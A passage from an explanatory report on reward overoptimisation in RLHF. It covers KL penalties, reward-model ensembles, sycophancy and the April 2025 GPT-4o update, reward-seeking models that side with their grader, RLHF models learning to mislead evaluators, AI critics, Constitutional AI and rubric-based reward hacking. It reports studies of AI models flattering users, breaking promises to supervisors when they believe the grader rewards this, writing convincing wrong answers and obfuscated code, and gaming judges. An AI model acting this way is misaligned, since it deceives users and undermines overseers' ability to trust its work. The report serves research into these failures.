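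A weak KL penalty therefore only delays the fall, because the policy still passes the peak, but later. A strong enough penalty can stop the policy from getting that far, but it doesn't make the peak any higher. Choosing the right strength requires knowing roughly where the peak is. The reward model can't show this, so someone has to judge the policy's responses independently during training. Gao and colleagues also warned that their result might depend heavily on the training settings.

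The penalty can fail altogether if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. Suppose the reference model produces a certain worthless response one time in a million, and the reward model gives it a score of 1,000. A policy that produces this response 1% of the time gains about 10 points of average reward with a KL divergence of only 0.08 from the reference model, even though its real quality has dropped slightly.

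Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when a reward model's errors are "heavy-tailed", meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the base model. When errors are light-tailed, such as those on a bell curve, relaxing the penalty leads to ever greater real quality. The reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, so the worst case may be uncommon at present, though they expect that future sources of reward could behave differently.

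### Fresh labels

New labels can correct the reward model where the policy has moved, which is what the early Pong experiment with outdated labels lacked. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would predict if a developer retrained the reward model $k$ times along the way. Each round covers a distance of $d/k$, and adding up the rounds gives

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k)$$

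The extra term, $\beta d\ln k$, is the benefit of fresh labels. Under this formula, four rounds would put the peak four times as far away and make it four times as high. The formula assumes that every round is as productive as the first, and the researchers expected it to fail if the rounds became too short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with a simulated labeller and a small policy of 410 million parameters. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared entirely, and most methods improved little after the third round. Training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was also safer, because policies that carried on from the previous round often couldn't recover from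 early overoptimisation. However, restarting limits how far the policy can improve.

### Combining several reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust a high score only if they agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tried this with the gold-model method. Developers can average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three follow from one formula, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty:

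$$\tilde r = -\beta\ln\left(\text{average of } e^{-r/\beta}\right)$$

If three reward models give a response 3, 3 and 0, the combined score at $\beta = 1$ is about 1. A very large $\beta$ gives the average, 2, and a very small one gives the minimum, 0. The disagreement penalty approximates the combined score by subtracting the variance divided by $2\beta$ from the average, which here also gives 1. The formula therefore penalises disagreement more heavily when the KL penalty is weak (small $\beta$).

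None of this helps when the reward models make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation, and worked better when their members were pretrained separately instead of only fine-tuned separately. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because every member had similar errors. As with panels of labellers, adding members removes only independent errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training still converges on the policy that suits the ensemble's shared bias.

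Disagreement within an ensemble can also be a poor guide to error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 experiment in which the estimated uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their mistakes. Using that uncertainty to choose which pairs to label worked no better than choosing at random.

Of these remedies, fresh labels seem most likely to fix the cause, because they add information about the responses the policy now writes. But their value depends on who provides them. The gold-model experiments treat the labels as the truth, so they can measure how a policy exploits a reward model's mistakes about what labellers prefer. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments can't measure how a policy exploits the labellers' own mistakes. New labels from the same people may repeat those mistakes.

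## Sycophancy: labels that reward agreement

Fresh labels may repeat mistakes such as a preference for responses that agree with the user. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or useful. Suppose someone shows a language model a business plan for a shop that counts the same revenue twice. A polite response can praise the clear writing and still point out the error. If the user wants to open the shop even though it will earn little, helping them respects a legitimate choice. The model should withdraw its objection if the user explains that the second figure comes from a different product, but it is sycophantic to withdraw it only because the user sounded annoyed.

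The boundary isn't always this clear, because a user's doubt can be evidence. An accountant who says the sum is wrong gives the model a better reason to reconsider than someone who doesn't know bookkeeping. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways researchers measure sycophancy and noted that none of this work checks whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

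Many experiments test for sycophancy by asking factual questions and changing only what the user appears to believe. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta this way. When a user suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, a user said they really liked an argument that sunlight is a mixture of all colours, and Claude 2 called its premise accurate, but it called the same premise flawed under a different version of the prompt.

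These models are now several generations old, but the usual explanation for their behaviour still matters because it concerns the labels. On this account, labellers sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, the reward model learns this preference, and optimisation strengthens it in the policy. Any of these steps could fail. For example, a reward model might learn to reward accuracy more than agreement, and training would then make the policy less sycophantic.

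### What labellers choose

To find out what labellers had rewarded, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model that predicts the labeller's choice from these features:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

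Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's estimated effect. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs that weren't used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response was preferred, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Politeness, friendliness and empathy were separate features, so a preference for good manners doesn't fully explain the result. The effects were small, with no single feature changing a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Being truthful also made a response more likely to be preferred.

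The analysis also doesn't isolate sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which response agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", but a response that follows a user's stated preferences may be what they asked for. Some of the measured effect is therefore probably legitimate deference.

The researchers tested the preference more directly with 266 common misconceptions. In each case a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. Five labellers then chose between a response that convincingly agreed and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. They could not check facts online or elsewhere, so some may have picked the false response because it persuaded them, not because it agreed with the user.

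These labellers had not written the prompts either. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that labels are more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, because someone who holds a false belief may favour the response that agrees with it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, sycophantic labels are a greater risk in HH-RLHF, whose labellers judged responses to their own messages, and in any dataset built from users' ratings of their own conversations.

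### What reward models learn

Sharma and colleagues gave the same misconceptions to the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored the agreeing response above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time.

These figures come from a stress test. The researchers generated 4,096 agreeing responses to each prompt and kept the one that another Anthropic reward model scored highest, so the false responses were far more persuasive than usual. The 95% figure may also partly reflect a preference for detail, since the brief corrections gave no reasons.

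Shapira and colleagues used several public reward models to make a more even comparison. For each question on which the user held a false belief, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average scores. The endorsing responses scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer than when they tentatively suggested an answer.

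A bias on a third of prompts is serious, but the correction still earned a higher reward on most of them. The same reward model can therefore push a policy towards sycophancy on some questions and away from it on others.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the labels fit the Bradley–Terry model, whether the reward favours agreement depends on the average log-odds that labellers prefer agreement to correction. Counting how often they prefer agreement is therefore not enough to predict the direction. Suppose labellers prefer agreement 55% of the time in nine kinds of comparison, and correction 95% of the time in a tenth. The log-odds are about 0.20 in each of the nine and −2.94 in the tenth, which average to −0.11. The reward model will on average score corrections higher, even though labellers lean towards agreement in nine of the ten kinds, because they were nearly unanimous in the tenth.

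### When optimisation strengthens it

The target policy described earlier multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling. Suppose a share $p$ of the reference model's responses agree with the user's false belief and the rest correct it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing responses and $m_0$ its average over the correcting ones. The target's share of agreeing responses is then

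$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Shapira and colleagues show from this that training increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing response scores 0.5 more than every correction. At $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of $e$, and the share of agreeing responses goes from 20% to 40%. At $\beta = 0.1$, it goes to 97%. But if the reference model agreed only 1% of the time, the share at $\beta = 0.5$ would rise to 2.7%. Training has little sycophancy to amplify if the reference model already answers correctly whatever the user seems to believe.

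Stronger optimisation can also reverse the direction of the effect. Suppose all corrections score 1, while nine out of ten agreeing responses score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 3. Agreeing responses average only 0.3, and with a strong penalty ($\beta = 2$) their share falls from 20% to 17%. With a weaker penalty ($\beta = 0.5$), the charming responses become common enough to raise the share to 58%. A developer who tested only the strong penalty would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

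Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction with best-of-$n$ sampling. They split the prompts by whether the reward model favoured agreement or correction when scoring a different model's responses. As $n$ grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. Some of this follows from selecting by score, but the experiment also shows that a bias measured on one model's responses carries over to another's. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT model it started from.

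The earlier results from Anthropic are mixed, as this account would predict. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to users' tastes and to repeat their mistakes. Yet when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the selected responses repeated fewer mistakes and deferred less to users' wrong answers. In a separate 52-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning increased sycophancy in feedback and answers but had no clear effect on how often the model repeated users' mistakes. Optimisation can therefore worsen some forms of sycophancy without reliably worsening all of them, and in Claude 2 it failed to remove the sycophancy that was present before reinforcement learning.

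### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In one widely shared conversation, it congratulated a user on stopping prescribed psychiatric medication.

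OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which came out within days, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, added that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data, and that each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

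One of the changes added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believed that the changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the increase in sycophancy, because such feedback can favour agreeable responses.

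This can happen even when no single reward is new or extreme. Suppose an honest correction scores 0.5 points higher than agreement on the primary reward but 1 point lower on user approval. If the primary reward makes up 60% of the total and user approval 40%, the correction gains 0.3 points from the primary reward and loses 0.4 from user approval, so agreement scores 0.1 points higher overall.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI released the update because the users' reactions were positive, and later called this the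 wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between responses and how much people used the product. If training on approval data had pushed the model towards flattery, a trial that also measured approval would tend to make the change look like an improvement. The testers' vague unease was better evidence because they weren't judging responses to their own problems.

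By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards, it undertook to:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process;
- let problems with behaviour or personality block a release even when user trials look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
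- in some cases, let volunteers try a model before its general release.

It also said it would revise how it collects feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for much more.

The episode supports the causal argument, but it isn't a controlled test. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data. The account also suggests that a reward can restrain sycophancy, since OpenAI said the older reward had been doing so.

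### Sycophancy before preference training

Models can be sycophantic before they are trained on preference labels. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, and concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the source of sycophancy in 13 published model versions from five families, taken from different points in training. They found two sycophantic behaviours with different origins. One, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every version with any later training.

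Pretraining alone doesn't seem to make a model back down when a user objects, so something in later training does. But some of the later versions had only been through SFT, so preference labels can't be the only cause. According to OpenAI, the example responses used in SFT may come from people or from existing models, so a tendency to apologise and back down could pass from one model to another without any labeller choosing it.

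The objection is strongest against the claim that labels create sycophancy, and much weaker against the claim that they amplify it. In the formula above, training can't increase agreement unless the reference model already agrees some of the time, so the agreement it amplifies must have an earlier source. The objection does show that perfect labels wouldn't be enough to remove sycophancy unless training with them actively favours correction.

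### Models that seek to please their grader

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. A related worry is that a model learns to do what it believes its grader (whatever scores its responses) will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model trying to please the grader behaves the same way as one trying to do the task properly whenever the grader rewards good work.

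Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models favour the grader or the user by changing what the models believed each preferred. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that graders reward a compact way of writing Python code while users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes graders reward, the model is giving more weight to the grader than to the user. Repeating the test with OpenAI's leadership in place of users shows whether the model also favours the grader over its developer. The researchers instilled the beliefs through training rather than the prompt because a capable model might treat a grader's preference in its prompt as a test.

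They applied the method to several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set users, developers and an invented European regulation against one another, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little between versions.

Another test had the model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then gave it a task it could finish only by using that tool.

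| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the belief that graders reward honesty changed its behaviour, not the belief that they reward completion. A model like this could look honest in testing and stop being honest once it concluded that nobody was grading honesty.

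*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model that always skips difficult software tests is hacking its reward, but it may do so out of habit, without any idea of a grader. A model can also do both. Redwood Research trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, and that version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

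The o3 run isn't evidence about human preference labels, since it trained for capabilities and the invented documents described automatic graders. The effect may also not generalize. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning for it to develop, but nobody has tested that explanation.

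In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues proposed a mathematical account of why such traits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore one possible pressure, the variety of training tasks. A trick for passing one kind of software test earns no reward on a different task, but working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on all of them. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is diverse enough.

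Agreement with the user might spread through preference training for the same reason. A model can agree without knowing the subject, so if labellers reward agreement even slightly, agreeing can raise the model's score on prompts about medicine, poetry and tax alike.

### Remedies and recent results

Sharma and colleagues tried a simple remedy that needed no new labels. Before the reward model scored a response, they added an exchange in which the user asks for the truth and the assistant agrees to provide it. Selecting responses with this version gave less sycophantic results than using the ordinary reward model, but both fell far short of a perfect judge, one that always preferred truthful responses. On the hardest misconceptions, they sampled 4,096 responses from a model instructed to be sycophantic. The response ranked best by the ordinary reward model was still sycophantic about 75% of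 the time, compared with about 25% for the perfect judge.

Another option is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

$$\lambda = \beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If $m_1$ is no larger than $m_0$, no penalty is needed. In the example with the rare charming response, the penalty at $\beta = 0.5$ is 0.86 points. This penalty returns agreement to the reference model's 20% and otherwise changes the trained policy as little as possible, but it doesn't remove the sycophancy already present in the reference model.

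They didn't test the penalty in training, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-$n$ sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. The penalty is difficult to apply because the software has to detect both when the user is wrong and when a response agrees. A policy trained against an unreliable detector may learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the detector misses, such as choosing which facts to mention.

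Developers can also train directly for honesty. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage truthfulness and other traits. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a 20-billion-parameter open model, including improvements in subject areas that the training hadn't covered. The gains on other models were much weaker, which they attributed mainly to the quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve.

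A single remedy may not work for every kind of sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed kinds in 948 situations where a user applied social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the right kind 57.8% of the time, but the three kinds were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from the fourteenth layer onwards. An intervention that suppresses one kind could therefore leave another untouched, and developers might not be able to tell from the responses alone which kind remained.

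Companies now publish sycophancy results for new models. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.5, which it has since replaced, scored 70–85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues reported less encouraging results for open models. A model that treats a user's objection as evidence should give up uncertain answers more readily than confident ones. When the user named an alternative answer, most of the models with later training gave up both equally often.

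## Supervising work that labellers cannot judge reliably

Preference training relies on the premise that judging a response is easier than producing one. People found the simulated backflip described earlier, for example, much easier to judge than to program. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) write in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that RLHF exploits this advantage. They predict that it will disappear as models improve, because even experienced experts will be unable to assess the models' work reliably.

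How much easier it is to check work than to produce it depends on the task. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute or two, while solving it can take an hour. Other work is easy to judge only with enough time or the right tools. Someone who has just read a long story can spot a false claim about its plot, but someone with three minutes to search the text may miss it. A program is much easier to judge if the labeller can run it on many inputs.

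Judging work is sometimes harder than producing it. A language model can write a literature review with 50 references in a minute, but a careful reader may need days to check whether each reference supports its sentence. Judging can also require the same insight as doing the work. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a user asks for a Python function that opens only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". This looks right, but a file in a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass. A programmer who would make this mistake when writing the function would probably also miss it when reviewing one.

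Training can make the problem worse because it favours responses that pass the labellers' checks, including some that are wrong in ways the checks don't catch.

### More approval, but no more right answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's verdicts on two models' work before and after preference training. One model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could also read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and they could run it and write tests.

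The researchers knew the correct verdicts because people without a time limit had settled the answers to the questions and written an average of 34 tests for each coding problem.

They trained the question-answering model with PPO against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the way people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests.

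Correctness barely improved under any of these rewards, but evaluators approved more of the models' work. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong responses approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
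| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Tossing a coin would give an error rate of 50%, so in one case the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

Before training, the question-answering model's wrong answers were often easy to spot. It might argue for one answer and end by defending the other, or invent evidence unrelated to the question. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence, such as made-up statistics, was more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

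The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct responses, and their wrong ones misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

The models had only seven billion parameters and are now old, and evaluators with more time or expertise might have made fewer mistakes. In the programming experiment, the reward imitated hasty checking, so the result does not show what real preference labels would do. The researchers also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than guessing on their own model.

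### AI critics

One response is to give labellers an AI assistant that points out errors. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique code. They used the usual RLHF procedure, but labellers first needed a way to tell a good critique from one that only sounded plausible.

The researchers therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, describe each bug, and check that an existing critic sometimes missed it. When the contractors then compared critiques of that code, they knew at least one real problem that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without these planted bugs did much worse, probably because labellers agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

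On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example, so haste can't explain the gap. McAleese and colleagues think people caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the relevant software library.

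CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more false ones. People working with CriticGPT wrote much more thorough critiques than people working alone, and they included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the response and could see the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the response's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Some of the difference comes from the critic selecting suspicious responses, which is useful in itself, but some reviewers may also have believed incorrect critiques.

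The study did not test whether labels made with a critic's help produce a better policy. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs will improve the policy, but warn that critics could introduce new, consistent biases into the labels. Developers have since taken different approaches to this risk. HelpSteer3's labellers could not use language models, while Skywork-Reward-V2's could.

### Labels from written principles

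Anthropic went further and had a model produce the labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to avoid harmful responses without human labels about harm. People wrote 16 principles, called a constitution, and a few worked examples. Under one principle, the model picks the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

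The procedure starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, so it will often assist with harmful requests:

1. The model responds to a prompt designed to elicit harmful behaviour, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. Software picks a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its own response in that light. The model might write that hacking the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy.
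3. The model rewrites the response to fix the problem. The researchers repeated the criticism and revision four times for each of about 183,000 prompts.
4. A pretrained model trains to imitate the revised responses, along with ordinary helpful ones. This is a form of SFT.
5. The resulting model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. Another model reads both, along with a randomly chosen principle, and judges which is better.
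6. A reward model trains on these AI labels about harm, mixed with about 135,000 human labels about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

The criticisms in step 2 were often inaccurate or exaggerated. In one example about shoplifting, the fourth criticism was that discussing the law might be too intense for young children, although the user had not mentioned children. The first revision still usually removed most of the harmful content. For large models, asking directly for a revision worked almost as well as asking for a criticism first.

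In step 5, the judging model gives a probability instead of a simple choice. If it gives response A a probability $q$ of being better, the reward model's loss is

$$-q\ln P(A \text{ beats } B) - (1-q)\ln P(B \text{ beats } A)$$

If a label gives response A a probability $q$ of being better than response B, the loss is lowest when the reward model gives A the same probability. In the Bradley–Terry model, this means a score difference of $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 0.41 for a probability of 60% and 4.6 for 99%. These graded labels worked much better than labels that only picked the better response.

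When the judging model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues limited them to between 40% and 60%, so fitting the labels never required a score difference above 0.41 between two responses. Without this limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

Human evaluators judged the final models less harmful than models trained on human labels about harm, at a given level of helpfulness. The new models also almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", which were common in the earlier models. But the comparison was not entirely fair, because Anthropic had collected the human labels by asking which response was more harmful or harmless, which probably rewarded evasion. For the final evaluation, it told people to prefer responses that engaged with the request. Part of the improvement may therefore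 have come from clearer instructions, which human labellers could have followed too.

The method didn't prevent overoptimisation. With too much training, the policy scolded users or added stock reassurances, such as telling them they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. With human labels, a similar correction could have required collecting new data.

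### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google tested AI and human labels on the same comparisons, which Bai and colleagues had not done. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The team took existing pairs of responses with human labels and had a large version of Google's PaLM 2 label them again. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 policy.

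Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. They preferred the policy trained on human labels to the SFT model 73% and 64% of the time, respectively. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they showed no significant preference. In a test of harmlessness, they judged 88% of responses harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% for the SFT model. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

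The AI labeller chose the same summary as people 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compare this with an estimated 73–77% for human labellers, but the comparison favours the AI because the 78% figure covers only summaries where the original labeller had been very confident. A smaller AI labeller agreed with people 62.7% of the time and showed more position bias, which the researchers reduced by averaging its verdicts with the summaries shown in both orders.

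An AI judge can also score each new response from one to ten during training, without a reward model. In one experiment on summaries, people preferred the policy trained this way to one trained through a reward model 60% of the time, with the same small AI model supplying the feedback in both cases. This method doesn't depend on labels collected earlier, but the policy can still learn to produce responses that the judge mistakenly scores too highly.

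These results show that AI labels can replace human ones on tasks that people judge reasonably well. They provide little evidence about harder tasks, because people also judged the final policies. If the AI labeller had rewarded errors that people overlook, the evaluators would have missed them.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric breaks the judgement into a list of narrower questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a reference answer to work from. An AI judge then decides which criteria a response meets. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

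$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake.

An invented rubric for the earlier example, the user whose chest feels tight on the stairs, has two essential criteria: the response mentions heart disease, and it recommends seeing a doctor soon. Discussing stress is an important criterion, and suggesting a way to relax is optional. The last criterion covers a mistake to avoid, and a response meets it by not ruling out a serious cause. The weights add up to 3.9. The reassuring response meets the last three criteria and scores 1.9/3.9, or 0.49. The response that mentions heart disease misses only the relaxation exercise and scores 0.92. The labeller who preferred the reassuring response could probably have checked each criterion without medical training.

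Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. In their most successful method, the judge read the rubric but gave one overall rating instead of adding up the weights. They also compared different sources of reward in one experiment.

| What the AI judge used to rate responses | HealthBench score |
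|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| An AI-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the benefit came from giving the judge information about what a good answer contains, with or without a rubric. HealthBench also grades responses with rubrics, which may favour models trained with rubrics. The best rubric method's relative improvement over simple ratings was at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with 31% on HealthBench. In the main HealthBench comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards during training and graded the results, so responses that exploited its mistakes could have looked like improvements.

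### High marks for worse responses

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a later study also from Scale AI, suggests that this is a serious problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. They then used three leading models from different companies to check the judges' decisions.

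Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the policy had newly met according to its judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, all three checkers rejected 39% of these new successes early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, they rejected between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

The growth of the gap between the training judge's scores and a better judge's scores matters more than the gap's initial size. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias only shifts a judge's scores by a constant, so it can't explain why the training judge's scores keep rising while the better judge's scores fall.

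The judges often gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion, implied something it should have stated, or merely mentioned the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but both made the different kinds in almost the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that such errors are a basic limitation of judging by rubric. But OpenAI made both judges, so the similarity could partly reflect how it trains its models.

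Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward the wrong thing. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three checkers preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

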